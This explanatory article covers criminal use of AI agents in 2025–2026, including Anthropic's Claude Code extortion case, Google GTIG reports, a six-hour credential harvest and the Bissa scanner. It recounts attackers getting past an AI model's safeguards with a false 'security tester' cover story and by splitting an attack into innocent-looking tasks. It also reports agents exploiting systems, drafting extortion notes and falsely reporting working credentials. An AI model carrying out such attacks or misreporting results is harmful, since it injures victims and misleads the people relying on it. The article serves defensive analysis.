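# How profit-driven criminals used AI agents in 2026 to scan targets, fix failed attack steps and find victims

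## What are AI agents, and how did criminals come to use them?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It takes an action, reads the result and chooses its next action until the task is done. Programmers use agents to write and repair software, and offices use them to search files and fill in forms. During 2025 and 2026, several companies caught attackers using the same kind of software to break into computer systems. Some of these attackers worked for governments, while others wanted money. In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the part of Google that tracks attackers, disclosed a case in which a suspected criminal's agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. Credentials are passwords, tokens or keys that grant access to an account or service.

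### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot takes in text and returns text, so its user has to carry out and check whatever it proposes. Suppose a programmer maintains a library's lending website, and one of its automatic tests fails because the site calculates a wrong return date. She pastes the code into a chatbot, which returns a corrected version. She then has to put the correction into the right file, run the test again and, if it still fails, copy the new error message back into the chat.

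A coding agent, which is an AI agent that can write and run code, takes over that middle part. The programmer states once that she wants the failing test to pass without breaking the others. The model receives this goal and a list of tools, such as opening a file, changing a line or running a program. It first requests to run the test. The model cannot run anything itself, so an ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. In this case, the result is an error message showing that, for a book borrowed for two weeks on 15 February 2028, the site gave the due date as 1 March instead of 29 February. Using this longer input, the model then requests to open the file that calculates dates.

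That is one cycle of action, result and next action. In later cycles, the agent finds a line that sets February to 28 days in every year, changes it, reruns the tests, sees that a second test now fails, and fixes that failure too. It stops when every test passes or it reaches a limit the programmer set.

A chatbot and an agent can run on the same model, but they differ in the program around it and the permissions the user grants. An agent's program sends each error message straight back to the model, so the agent tries again within seconds of a failed step, without needing anyone at the keyboard. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) emphasizes this autonomy, defining agentic AI as systems that reason through complex tasks, make independent decisions and carry out several steps "without constant human oversight". The word "constant" allows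 for a person who approves the important steps, as happened in several of the cases below.

Instruction files and multi-agent frameworks make agents more useful for long jobs. An instruction file is a text file containing an agent's goals, procedures and accumulated knowledge, so the user does not have to explain them each time. A multi-agent framework is software that lets several AI agents divide a task and pass results to each other. Software companies use both every day, and both appear in the criminal cases.

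### The stages of a profit-driven intrusion

A break-in for money has four stages: finding targets, gaining access, collecting data and turning the result into money. These stages have always required different levels of skill.

Finding targets begins with vulnerability scanning, the automatic checking of many systems for known security flaws. Conventional scanners have done this for decades, and a beginner can run one. Reading the results took experience, because a scan can return thousands of possible weaknesses, only a few of which an attacker can use.

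Gaining access took the most expertise. An attacker may log in with a stolen credential, trick an employee, or use an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a security flaw to gain access or control. An exploit often fails on a system set up slightly differently from the one it was written for, and someone who understands both the exploit and the system has to adapt it. The first account an attacker gets into is usually a minor one, so they must then work towards more powerful accounts and other machines, which security specialists call lateral movement.

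Copying data is easy once the attacker has found it. Finding the valuable records in an unfamiliar network, perhaps in a foreign language, used to take hours of reading by someone who knew how companies store data. The last stage takes commercial judgement more than technical skill, because the attacker has to work out how much the victim can pay, which threat will frighten it most, and whether another buyer would pay more for the data.

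Criminals have long made up for scarce skills by specialising and trading with one another. In early 2026, for example, a criminal group called TeamPCP planted credential-stealing code in widely used software packages. According to the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the group then made money from the stolen credentials by partnering with data-theft extortionists and with ransomware gangs, who lock a victim's files and charge for the key. An agent that can do the specialists' work would let one person do the whole job. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) that this had begun to happen, because people with few technical skills had used AI to develop ransomware, work that would once have taken years of training.

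### Google's investigators and their reports

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) studies government-backed attackers, influence campaigns and serious cybercrime networks that threaten Google, its users or its customers. It draws on its own research, misuse of Google's Gemini models and cases handled by Mandiant, an incident-response firm that Google bought in 2022. Organisations that suspect a break-in hire Mandiant's investigators, who use logs and leftover files to reconstruct what the attackers did.

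These sources show different parts of an attack. When a criminal misuses Gemini, Google can see the requests but often not what the criminal did with the answers. Mandiant's investigators see the damage in the victim's network, but they learn about the AI only if the attacker left traces of it there. Connecting the two takes work, and Google Threat Intelligence Group didn't report a better understanding of how requests to Gemini led to real operations until its account of the last quarter of 2025.

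The AI Threat Tracker reports grew out of a study that Google published in January 2025 on the misuse of chatbots during 2024. TechTarget reported that government-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini but had not found any novel technique or vulnerability. They used it for research, translation and debugging code, then carried out their attacks themselves. Google updated these findings in November 2025 and in February and May 2026. Two later editions of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) were subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy* (September) and *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (16 November).

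### Two cases from 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic published the first detailed account of a criminal using a coding agent. The criminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it, without encrypting anything. Anthropic counted at least 17 organisations potentially affected within about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

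The agent worked at every stage of the attacks. It scanned thousands of the gateways employees use to reach an internal network from outside, and sorted the vulnerable ones by country and technology. During live intrusions it looked for the most important machines, extracted credentials and advised on reaching more powerful accounts. It wrote malware and suggested ways to disguise it when security software caught it. Afterwards it organised the stolen records and analysed the victims' finances to work out a suitable ransom. It also drafted the ransom notes, quoting exact financial figures and employee numbers and threatening each victim with the regulations of its sector. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

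The criminal supplied the purpose and the method. An instruction file listed preferred attack techniques, explained how to prioritize targets, and included a cover story that the user was a security tester with official contracts. In the sample records that Anthropic simulated to illustrate the case, the user also provides access details, drops some targets to focus on one, and asks the agent to fix broken tools.

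It is harder to say how independent the agent was, because Anthropic described the case in two ways. In August it stressed that Claude Code had made "both tactical and strategic decisions" and that a single operator could now have the impact of a whole criminal team. In November, comparing the case with a newer one, the company wrote that humans had remained very much in the loop. Both descriptions can be true if the criminal gave directions throughout and the agent decided how to carry them out. The comparison with a team is Anthropic's judgement, as the company did not measure what the same person could have done without the agent. It also did not say how many victims paid.

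The newer case was espionage, but it is relevant here because Anthropic estimated how the work was divided between people and AI. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributed the operation, which it detected in mid-September 2025, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

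The attackers built a multi-agent framework around Claude Code. It split each attack into small technical jobs, such as checking a service for flaws or testing a credential, and gave them to separate agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms conducting defensive tests. The agents mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen credentials and sorted the data they had copied. People chose the targets and gave approval at a few points: before agents used an exploit, moved through a network with stolen credentials, or took data out. In one sequence Anthropic described, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving.

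Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the volume and speed of the requests, which reached several per second. This figure measures the amount of work rather than its importance, since choosing a target takes little time but determines everything that follows. Claude also reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regarded this unreliability as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

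The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs that security testers use every day, and its own development work went into connecting them to the model. Any criminal able to build or obtain such connecting software could attempt something similar, and Anthropic expected less experienced and poorer groups to do so. Its later analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 is consistent with that expectation. Anthropic concluded that orchestration, the ability to organise the work of models and tools, had replaced technical skill as what separated high-risk from low-risk actors. The sample contains only people the company caught, so it may miss the most careful operators.

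### Google's trackers from November 2025 to May 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, described malware that contacts a language model while it runs. The Russian state group APT28 used one such program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. The program sent a prepared request to a model, received commands for collecting documents and system information, and ran them without any check. Another, PROMPTFLUX, asked Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Its file names resembled those that financially motivated actors use, but it was still experimental and could not yet compromise a victim's device.

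Neither program was an agent in the sense of the library example. The human author had set the request in advance, the model filled in a piece of code, and no result went back to the model to shape a next step. QUIETVAULT, which Google had seen in real operations, came closer to being one. It stole developers' credentials, then used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more.

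In the February 2026 edition, which covered the last months of 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that financially motivated criminals were experimenting with AI but had made no breakthroughs in developing AI tools. A typical product was COINBAIT, a set of fake web pages that imitated a large cryptocurrency exchange to collect passwords. Its makers had apparently used Lovable, a commercial service that builds websites from users' descriptions. AI produced the pages, but people still had to lure victims to them. Google linked part of the activity to a criminal group known for contacting its targets by text message and phone.

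Google reported growing interest in agents among criminals, governments and politically motivated hackers, but no evidence yet of "these capabilities being used in the wild". That seems to conflict with Anthropic's account of the Chinese campaign three months earlier. Google made the remark right after mentioning one advertised tool, so it may have meant something narrower than the wording suggests. The two companies also monitor different models. Anthropic could see only how attackers used Claude, and Google doesn't have that view of a rival's customers.

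By May 2026 Google had its own examples, and the clearest instance of the agent cycle was PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that the security company ESET had discovered. The program sends Gemini the operator's goal and a description of what is on the phone's screen. Gemini works out the next step towards the goal and returns an instruction to tap or swipe at a particular spot. The program carries out the instruction and sends the next description. Google Threat Intelligence Group did not attribute PROMPTSPY to any known group.

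The same edition contained the case that drew the most attention, in which criminals had a zero-day exploit. A zero-day is a security flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and for which no patch exists. Several prominent criminal actors had joined forces to attack a large number of systems at once. Among their exploits, Google found a script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for administering computers over the web. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code sent to a phone. The script was useful only to someone who already had a valid user name and password, which helps explain why criminals collect stolen credentials in bulk.

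The flaw was a logic error. A developer had written a fixed assumption of trust into the program that contradicted the rule that every user must give the second proof. Conventional testing tools look for crashes and dangerous handling of input, and this flaw involved neither. A language model can compare what the developer evidently intended with what the code allows, and Google Threat Intelligence Group considers the leading models good at finding such contradictions.

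Google expressed "high confidence" that an AI model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. It based this on the script, which contained long textbook-style explanations, neat help menus and a severity rating that a model had made up. It did not have the criminals' exchanges with a model. The script is good evidence that a model wrote it, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have noticed the flaw and then asked for the code. Google did not identify the model, though it said it did not believe Gemini was involved, and Fortune (2026) noted that it shared little about the attackers or their target. The published evidence also doesn't show that the criminals used an agent, because a chatbot could have produced the same script.

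In this case, people formed the partnership and planned the campaign. It is unclear whether the exploit would have worked for them. Google warned the software's maker and believes it may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) added that the criminals' mistakes had probably hampered the exploit, but Google's own account does not mention this. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told reporters that for every zero-day traceable to AI there were probably many more. He may be right, but he gave no count, and an AI-written exploit would be hard to recognise if its author had removed the tell-tale comments.

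Google's main example of agents attacking organisations from outside was still a suspected Chinese actor in May, but by September it was a suspected criminal. The suspected Chinese actor used agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One agent kept a running record of the targets' exposed systems and switched between search tools according to what it found, while a multi-agent framework looked for flaws and tested whether they were real. A human chose the targets and the software, but Google Threat Intelligence Group saw little sign of supervision after that.

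## What happened in the six-hour credential theft that Google described?

Mandiant investigated the campaign, which took place in the second quarter of 2026. The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, the computing power and storage that a company rents from a provider over the internet, and set up a multi-agent framework there to collect credentials belonging to others. Planning, building and running the harvest took less than six hours, and the attacker obtained thousands of credentials. *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (Markovic, 2026) gives the most detailed press account.

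### From the break-in to the harvest

Google has not explained how the attacker got into the cloud systems. Most accounts treat the break-in as a separate first step, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* counts the six hours from when it was complete. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* instead reports that AI agents both compromised the cloud and harvested the credentials within the six hours. But ITPro's version is a one-sentence summary, and the sentence from Google that other outlets quote mentions AI only in connection with the harvest. The attacker was therefore probably already inside when the six hours began. It is not known how long the break-in took or whether AI helped with it.

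A hijacked cloud account gives an attacker computers to work from, at the owner's expense. It also provides cover, because security systems are more likely to block traffic from IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet) with a bad history. This attacker's traffic came from a legitimate organisation's addresses, so other companies' defences were less likely to block it.

The attacker then combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instruction files. The news site CyberInsider describes the files as operational playbooks written in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and lists. An IT department's playbook, for example, might tell an agent to check every server for missing updates, record the results in one place, and later retry any server that doesn't respond.

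The word "chatbot" is confusing here because this system did more than return text, and press accounts differ on what the chatbot did. EconoTimes' *Google Details AI-Driven Theft of Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that the chatbot itself ran the scans, which would make it a coding agent. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attacker used the chatbot to build the framework, which may then have run on a different model. The difference matters for stopping such a campaign, because a company that hosts a coding agent can see each request and cut off the account partway through. If its chatbot only wrote the software, the company would have seen a programming job and none of the attack.

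Once running, the framework scanned for vulnerabilities and stole credentials. Google has not said which flaws it looked for or where the credentials were stored. GTIG's John Hultquist called the operation a "mass exploitation campaign", which suggests the agents searched many organisations' systems for known flaws and took passwords and keys from the ones they could get into. This would also explain why Google calls the credentials "third-party", since they would have belonged to people and organisations other than the one whose cloud the attacker had hijacked.

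### The division of work between the attacker and the agents

The attacker chose the goal, obtained the cloud access, and supplied the prompt and the instruction files. Google says that, "without manual intervention", the agents managed the series of vulnerability scans, fixed problems as they arose, and changed IP addresses.

These tasks differ in how much they needed AI. Changing addresses is the simplest. A site that receives hundreds of probing requests from one address will usually block it, so attackers switch to another, and ordinary scripts have done this for years. Google's phrase, "IP rotation logic", sounds like a fixed rule that the agents carried out. Managing scans takes more judgement if the agent uses earlier results to decide what to check next, although a script can also work through a list. Scripts handle unexpected problems badly. When a conventional program hits an error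 its author did not foresee, it stops or skips the item, and a person has to read the error message and change the code. An agent can do this itself, as the coding agent did when it repaired the library's date calculation.

It is less clear whether the attacker or the AI did most of the planning and building. Google wrote that the attacker used the chatbot, prompt and instructions "to plan, build, and execute" the campaign, but its claim about working without intervention covers only the three tasks above. Google's wording could describe an attacker who dictated a detailed plan or one who asked for a plan and accepted the first one offered, which would require much less skill.

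SiliconANGLE calls the instruction files preconfigured and CyberInsider calls them predefined, so the attacker probably had them ready before the campaign began. If so, the six hours don't include the time spent writing and testing them, which could have been an afternoon or several weeks. The attacker may also have copied them from someone else or had a model write them.

Some coverage describes the agents' independence more cautiously than Google did. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, writes of "little manual input", and CyberInsider says the agents did not need continuous human input. Both descriptions allow for a person checking in occasionally. Google's wording is stronger for the tasks it names, but it does not rule out an attacker who was watching and could have intervened. Anthropic identified specific moments in the 2025 Chinese espionage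 campaign when a person had to give approval, but Google has described none in this case.

### The result, and what Google withheld

The only figure given for the stolen credentials is "thousands". That means at least 2,000, or more than five a minute over six hours, and the true pace must have been faster because the six hours also included planning and building. The figure does not show how many organisations lost credentials. A single badly protected server can hold hundreds of passwords and keys, so the thousands could have come from a few victims or many.

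The value of the many stolen credentials is equally uncertain, and the case does not yet show that the attacker profited from them. A stolen credential may open a company's whole cloud account, or it may have expired or belong to an unused test system. Google has not said how many of these worked. As EconoTimes notes, it also did not say what happened to them afterwards, and it named neither the attacker nor the organisation whose cloud the attacker used. None of the coverage identifies the AI model or gives a figure for financial losses.

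Mandiant saw the attacker's methods in unusual detail, probably because the framework ran on the victim's own infrastructure. Investigators called in by the victim could have found the prompt, the instruction files and the scan records on its machines. This would explain why Google describes how the attacker set up the agents but says so little about what came after, since a sale on a criminal market would leave no trace on those machines.

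Two instruction files that Techzine identifies as the playbooks for the six-hour campaign seem to belong to another case. Markovic and CyberInsider both place them on a separate criminal server, which ran a system called Recon and held more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Google described both cases in the same report but did not connect them, so the 23,800 figure is not a more exact count of the credentials taken in the six hours.

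### The wider report and the emphasis on speed

The campaign was the clearest criminal example in a report that Google Threat Intelligence Group published on 8 September 2026. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off* quotes the report's main claim that, over the previous quarter, attackers had gone beyond simple prompts and were using AI at several stages of an attack. Google acknowledged that attackers had long automated their work with scripts, but said groups were now upgrading these scripts into systems that could reason through complex tasks and make decisions "without the need for human oversight". In February it had defined agentic AI more cautiously, as working without *constant* oversight.

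Much of the report was about attacks on AI systems. Criminals had stolen companies' models, source code and prompts and threatened to publish them. One healthcare company lost drug research and an AI model. Attackers had also taken over paid AI accounts and cloud computers, and had planted malicious code in the open-source packages that programmers and their coding agents install. Google faced regular attempts to copy its models through distillation, which involves collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. Some of these campaigns used more than 100 million prompts, according to Mitchell.

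State groups appeared throughout, but their most advanced plans had not led to working attacks. One Chinese espionage group used Gemini to design a framework that would observe a target, reason about what to do and then act. The group was still trying to build it when Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved. The suspected criminal, meanwhile, had put a framework into use. This shows that an attacker with no known government backing could obtain a working system, but not that criminals are ahead of governments in general, since Google interrupted one project and learned of the other only through its results.

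According to CyberInsider, the researchers considered the six-hour campaign significant because of how quickly and independently the agents could organise existing techniques. Google did not present it as a technical advance. The report mentions no zero-day in connection with the case, and investigators were familiar with all of the individual steps.

Speed matters because defenders need time to react. In most companies, a security alert waits in a queue until an analyst looks at it and decides whether to call in others. Lojo (2026), in *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk*, argues that this process breaks down when the whole attack takes less than six hours. A campaign that began at eleven in the evening would be over by five in the morning, before the day shift arrived. In a statement to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials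 in Under Six Hours* (2026), Hultquist predicted that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

Automation may speed up the use of stolen credentials as well as their theft. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) points out that stolen passwords often sit unused long enough to give their owners a chance to change them. Automated systems could test and sort them immediately. That is a reasonable expectation, but Google has not reported that it happened in this case.

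It is difficult to say how much of the speed came from AI, because the coverage of the case does not estimate how long the same attacker would have taken without it. Conventional scripts, once written and working, can also scan a large part of the internet and collect credentials within hours. AI is more likely to have saved time on writing and repairing the code, so it matters that the six hours included building the system. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* claims more than the case supports if "reach" means ability. The attacker worked at a scale that might once have required a team, but breaking into many poorly protected systems takes different skills from breaking into a well-defended one.

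Google also limited its claims, but press reports differ on how. SiliconANGLE and eSecurity Planet wrote that Google had seen no fully autonomous attack in real use. CyberInsider reported more narrowly that Google had seen no system that both discovered zero-days and exploited them against real targets from start to finish without people. The six-hour campaign is compatible with either version, provided a human carried out the original break-in.

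The broader version of the September limit held only until November, when *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Google and Mandiant had found a framework that exploited flaws without human input. The software's makers had already issued patches for those flaws, so they were not zero-days, and the narrower version of the limit could still be true.

### Who was behind it?

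SecurityWeek presents the campaign as the work of TeamPCP, the group that planted credential-stealing code in software packages and that Google also tracks as UNC6780. It introduces TeamPCP as an example of how automation speeds up attacks, then quotes Google's sentence about the six hours. But the quoted sentence refers only to "The threat actor", and SecurityWeek gives no other evidence that this was TeamPCP.

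The other accounts treat the six-hour campaign as separate from UNC6780. Markovic describes the attacker as a "suspected financially motivated threat actor", and SiliconANGLE and EconoTimes use almost the same words, which probably come from Google's text. EconoTimes also says that Google did not identify the attacker. Infosecurity Magazine discusses UNC6780 at length and lists the six-hour campaign separately, as the work of an unnamed attacker. The Hacker News asked Google about TeamPCP's malware and published detailed answers, but it also treats the campaign as a separate matter.

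Google's choice of words also counts against SecurityWeek's reading. The company used the label UNC6780 elsewhere in the report, so it had no obvious reason to leave it out here. It also described TeamPCP as financially motivated, having watched the group sell what it stole. It called the motive in the six-hour case only "suspected", which would be odd if it believed the same group was responsible. According to SiliconANGLE, Hultquist also put groups like TeamPCP in a newer category that attacks the AI systems companies are installing, rather than simply using AI.

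TeamPCP could conceivably still be responsible. It was active in the same months and collected credentials in bulk, and a group known for poisoning software packages could also scan for vulnerable servers. Google has not publicly ruled it out, but nothing published ties it to the campaign. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* (2026), from the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, reports the arrest of two alleged TeamPCP members in Australia. If SecurityWeek's link to TeamPCP is mistaken, readers who accept it might wrongly conclude that the people behind the six-hour campaign were already in custody.

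It is unclear whether the attacker was one person or a group. The Hacker News and Infosecurity Magazine both call the attacker a group, but Google's term, "threat actor", can mean either. If one person did all this, the case would strongly support Anthropic's argument that a single criminal with agents can now do the work of a team, but if a dozen experienced criminals shared the preparation, it would be much weaker evidence of what AI added.

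## How do agents help with scanning and with repairing failed attack steps?

Several groups of attackers used a security flaw that researchers call React2Shell within a year of its discovery, some with AI and some apparently without. Comparing these attacks helps show what agents like those in the six-hour campaign add to conventional scanning.

### Mass scanning before AI

A conventional scanner sends a short request to each internet address on a list, compares the reply with the one a vulnerable system would give, and records the result. If the attacker has a working exploit, the scanner can send it to every system whose reply matched. None of this takes judgement, so one cheap computer can check a huge number of systems without anyone watching.

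React2Shell was a flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites, and Next.js, a popular framework based on it. The flaw let anyone on the internet run code on a vulnerable server without logging in. It became public on 3 December 2025, and Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* describes attackers adding it to their existing scanning routines within hours. Sophos reports that by 8 December the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that looks for exposed systems, had identified more than 165,000 vulnerable IP addresses.

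Later that month, a campaign that researchers named PCPcat broke into more than 59,000 servers in under 48 hours. Tech Newsday's *Over 59,000 Next.js servers hacked in 48 hours in credential-theft campaign* (2025) attributes this speed to assembly-line automation and does not mention AI. Cisco's research group, Talos, found a smaller operation that had used the same flaw to compromise at least 766 servers. Once the attackers had identified a vulnerable server, their software broke in, collected the credentials and sent them back. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the researchers found this required "no further manual interaction". The attackers could view the stolen credentials and statistics about the campaign on a web page.

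GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning traffic, found some signs of AI in the code that attackers sent to React2Shell targets. These were mainly long explanatory comments, which GreyNoise cautioned are not a reliable sign. It also said AI-assisted code was not yet standard in mass-scanning tools. Much of the traffic came from familiar botnets (networks of hijacked devices), whose operators copy and modify existing scripts.

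### When an attack step fails

A scanner's programmer has to decide in advance what each possible reply means. Suppose a scanner tests the library website from the earlier example and gets a login page instead of the expected reply. The library may have fixed the flaw, or the site may send every visitor to the login page first, so that the test never reached the vulnerable part. A simple scanner records "not vulnerable" in both cases, so in the second case the attacker misses a victim.

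A person can work out what went wrong, but it takes time. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, watched an attacker try to do this in the days after React2Shell became public. According to Techzine, the attacker spent 52 minutes on failed attempts and sent 116 requests, or about one every 27 seconds. Gridinsoft's *React2Shell Exploitation Goes Live* describes this activity as manual testing, in which attackers studied each response and adjusted the next attempt. Amazon linked much of the early activity to Chinese state groups, although shared networks made it hard to say who was behind any particular address. An hour of skilled work may be worthwhile for a spy who wants one particular system. A criminal would use the same technique, but cannot spend an hour on each failure when working through a list of a million addresses.

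An agent can do this work the same way the coding agent repaired the library's date calculation. It might guess that the login page intercepted the test, add a step to handle that, and try the new version on a system known to be vulnerable. If that works, the scanner can recheck all the sites it had ruled out for the same reason.

This kind of repair improves the tool itself, so the attacker makes it once and benefits at every later target. An agent can also adapt an attack to a single system, as the attacker in Amazon's example was trying to do by hand. That takes more work per victim, because the model has to read new replies and make new decisions each time. It makes more sense after a break-in, when the attacker already knows the target is worth the effort.

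In one criminal case, an AI agent carried out an average of nearly five commands per prompt. A single operator used it to break into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. According to Check Point Research, investigators recovered records of 1,088 prompts from the attacker, which led to 5,317 commands. Some of those commands were probably second attempts after an error, though the totals do not show how many. The ratio also shows that the operator kept typing new instructions throughout the campaign.

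Agents repair errors best when they can tell whether the repair worked. When a program crashes, it produces an error message, and if it stops crashing, the agent can tell that the change helped. A server that doesn't answer gives the agent much less information, because the cause could be a patch, a firewall or a network fault. The agent may then spend money on useless changes or report a success that never happened, as Claude did when it gave Chinese operators credentials that did not work.

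### The Bissa scanner

The best public evidence of criminals using agents to scan targets and repair failed attack steps comes from a server that one of them left exposed to the internet. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* analyses more than 13,000 files from the server, covering activity up to April 2026. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* names the researchers as Zach Stanford of Microsoft and Renzon Cruz of Palo Alto Networks, a security company. The files included the scanner's code, stolen data, logs and records of the operator's sessions with Claude Code. The session records showed what the operator had asked the AI to do, which investigators usually have to infer from the style of the attacker's code.

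The scanner that broke into the servers was a conventional program. One component fetched lists of possible targets, and a settings file specified which flaw to try. The program then sent the React2Shell exploit to each target. If the exploit worked, prewritten code searched the server for passwords, cloud access keys, cryptocurrency wallets and other secrets. The scanner packed the stolen configuration files into archives and uploaded them to an online storage service. The DFIR Report does not describe a language model making decisions about individual targets at any of these steps.

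The session records show the operator using Claude Code to read the scanner's code and understand how the program divided up its work. A large scanner runs many copies of itself at once. Each copy takes a batch of targets for a limited time, called a lease, and sends an acknowledgement when it has finished. If a copy crashes, its lease runs out and another copy can take over the batch. A mistake in this bookkeeping can make a scanner skip thousands of targets or check them twice without producing an error message. Finding the mistake requires comparing several parts of the code with the logs, which a coding agent can do in minutes.

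The operator also used Claude Code to troubleshoot misses and review the results of benchmarks, which are standard tests of how well or how fast a program runs and so show whether a change has helped. Other records contain Claude's reasoning as it assessed the scanner and planned improvements. Claude also documented the project in enough detail to rebuild parts of the component that fetched targets. This was useful because that component had already moved, and an older version at another web address no longer worked.

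The other agent software on the server was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. The operator had connected it to a Claude model, a web browser and the messaging service Telegram, which would have let them direct an agent from a phone. The researchers concluded that Claude Code and OpenClaw both helped to run, troubleshoot and extend the operation, but their evidence about Claude Code is more specific. For OpenClaw, they mostly describe how the operator had set it up rather than particular jobs it completed.

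The operator needed help understanding the code, perhaps because another person or a model had written it. Programmers also ask coding agents to explain their own old work, so this is weak evidence of a lack of skill. The DFIR Report considered the operator technically competent and the operation disciplined. The storage accounts date to September 2025, about three months before React2Shell became public. The operator was therefore already running some kind of collection system and added the new flaw to it later, as attackers did before AI.

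### How the operator chose among the victims

The scanner attacked whatever it could reach, and the operator then decided which victims deserved more attention. After each successful break-in, a one-line Telegram message went to a private chat with one human member. It identified the victim and summarised the type of system, the level of control the scanner had gained and the secrets within reach, so that person could look through hundreds of victims quickly.

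The operator also tested which stolen credentials still worked, then collected more data from organisations that looked valuable, especially in finance, cryptocurrency and retail. One victim was a mid-sized tax and financial advice firm. The server held its clients' bank details, tax records and social security numbers, along with direct evidence that the scanner had broken in. It also held supplier, invoice and bank-account data from a large digital-asset and payments company, and payroll records from another firm. In the last two cases the researchers could not tell how the attacker got in, so the scanner may not have been responsible.

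The DFIR Report describes the whole workflow as AI-enabled, including the sorting of victims. However, the specific tasks it lists for Claude Code concern the scanner, and a program can fill in a one-line alert from a template without AI. The evidence that AI repaired and improved the scanner is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI chose the victims.

### The arithmetic of a low hit rate

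The operation recorded more than 900 successful break-ins. The DFIR Report states in one place that the scanner checked millions of targets, and in another that it appeared capable of doing so. If it checked only one million, the hit rate was:

900 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0009, or 0.09 percent.

If the scanner checked one million targets, the success rate was 0.09 percent, or one in 1,111. If it checked five million, the rate was 0.018 percent, or about one in 5,600. If it could check millions but actually checked fewer than one million, the rate was higher than 0.09 percent.

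Such a low rate can be profitable only if each attempt costs almost nothing. If a person spent one minute on each of a million targets, the work would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time employment, and each success would take over 18 hours of labour. A language model that examined every target at one cent each would cost $10,000, or about $11 per success. A conventional scanner that cost a hundredth of a cent per target would do the same job for $100, or 11 cents per success. These prices are illustrative, but they show why an attacker would use a simple program for the million attempts and use the agent only to improve that program.

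A small repair to a scanner can also add many victims. If a fault made the scanner miss a quarter of the vulnerable systems, a list that yielded 900 victims would have contained 1,200. An agent that fixed the fault in one session would add the other 300. The DFIR Report does not say how much Claude's changes improved the Bissa scanner's results, so the actual gain could have been much larger or close to zero.

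The quality of the target list also matters. Even in December 2025, the 165,000 vulnerable addresses were only about one in 26,000 of the internet's roughly four billion IPv4 addresses. An attacker who picked addresses at random would have wasted nearly every attempt. The Bissa operator downloaded ready-made target lists instead.

Between 10 and 21 April 2026, the scanner uploaded configuration files with more than 30,000 distinct names to the operator's archives. Developers often store passwords and keys in these files, and keys for AI services were the largest category of credential. The archives contained over 65,000 entries in total, but that number overstates the theft because the scanner uploaded many files more than once.

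Thirty thousand files from 900 break-ins would average about 33 files per break-in. That is possible, since one server can host many projects, but the two figures may not cover the same victims. The researchers took the number of break-ins from a list of confirmed successes and the number of files from the storage archives. They gave no figure for the operator's income.

### The campaign against 19,000 servers

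A larger campaign used the same flaw in November 2026, almost a year after it became public. The security company CloudSEK documented it on 30 November in *React2Keys*, and press coverage followed in December, including Fadilpašić (2026), *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*. As in the Bissa case, the evidence came from the attacker's own systems, where investigators recovered a 1.9-million-line log of stolen data and more than 900,000 files.

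The main run lasted from 9 to 19 November. It compromised roughly 80 servers an hour and took more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 servers. ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) describes the attacker as financially motivated but unidentified.

The figure of more than 400 affected organisations is harder to interpret. *AI-Powered React2Keys Campaign Stole 50,000 Credentials From 400 Organizations* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all the stolen credentials came from these organisations, which would mean an average of nearly 50 servers each. But CloudSEK refers more narrowly to the cloud, AI and software-building systems of over 400 organisations, so the figure may cover only the organisations where the attacker got furthest.

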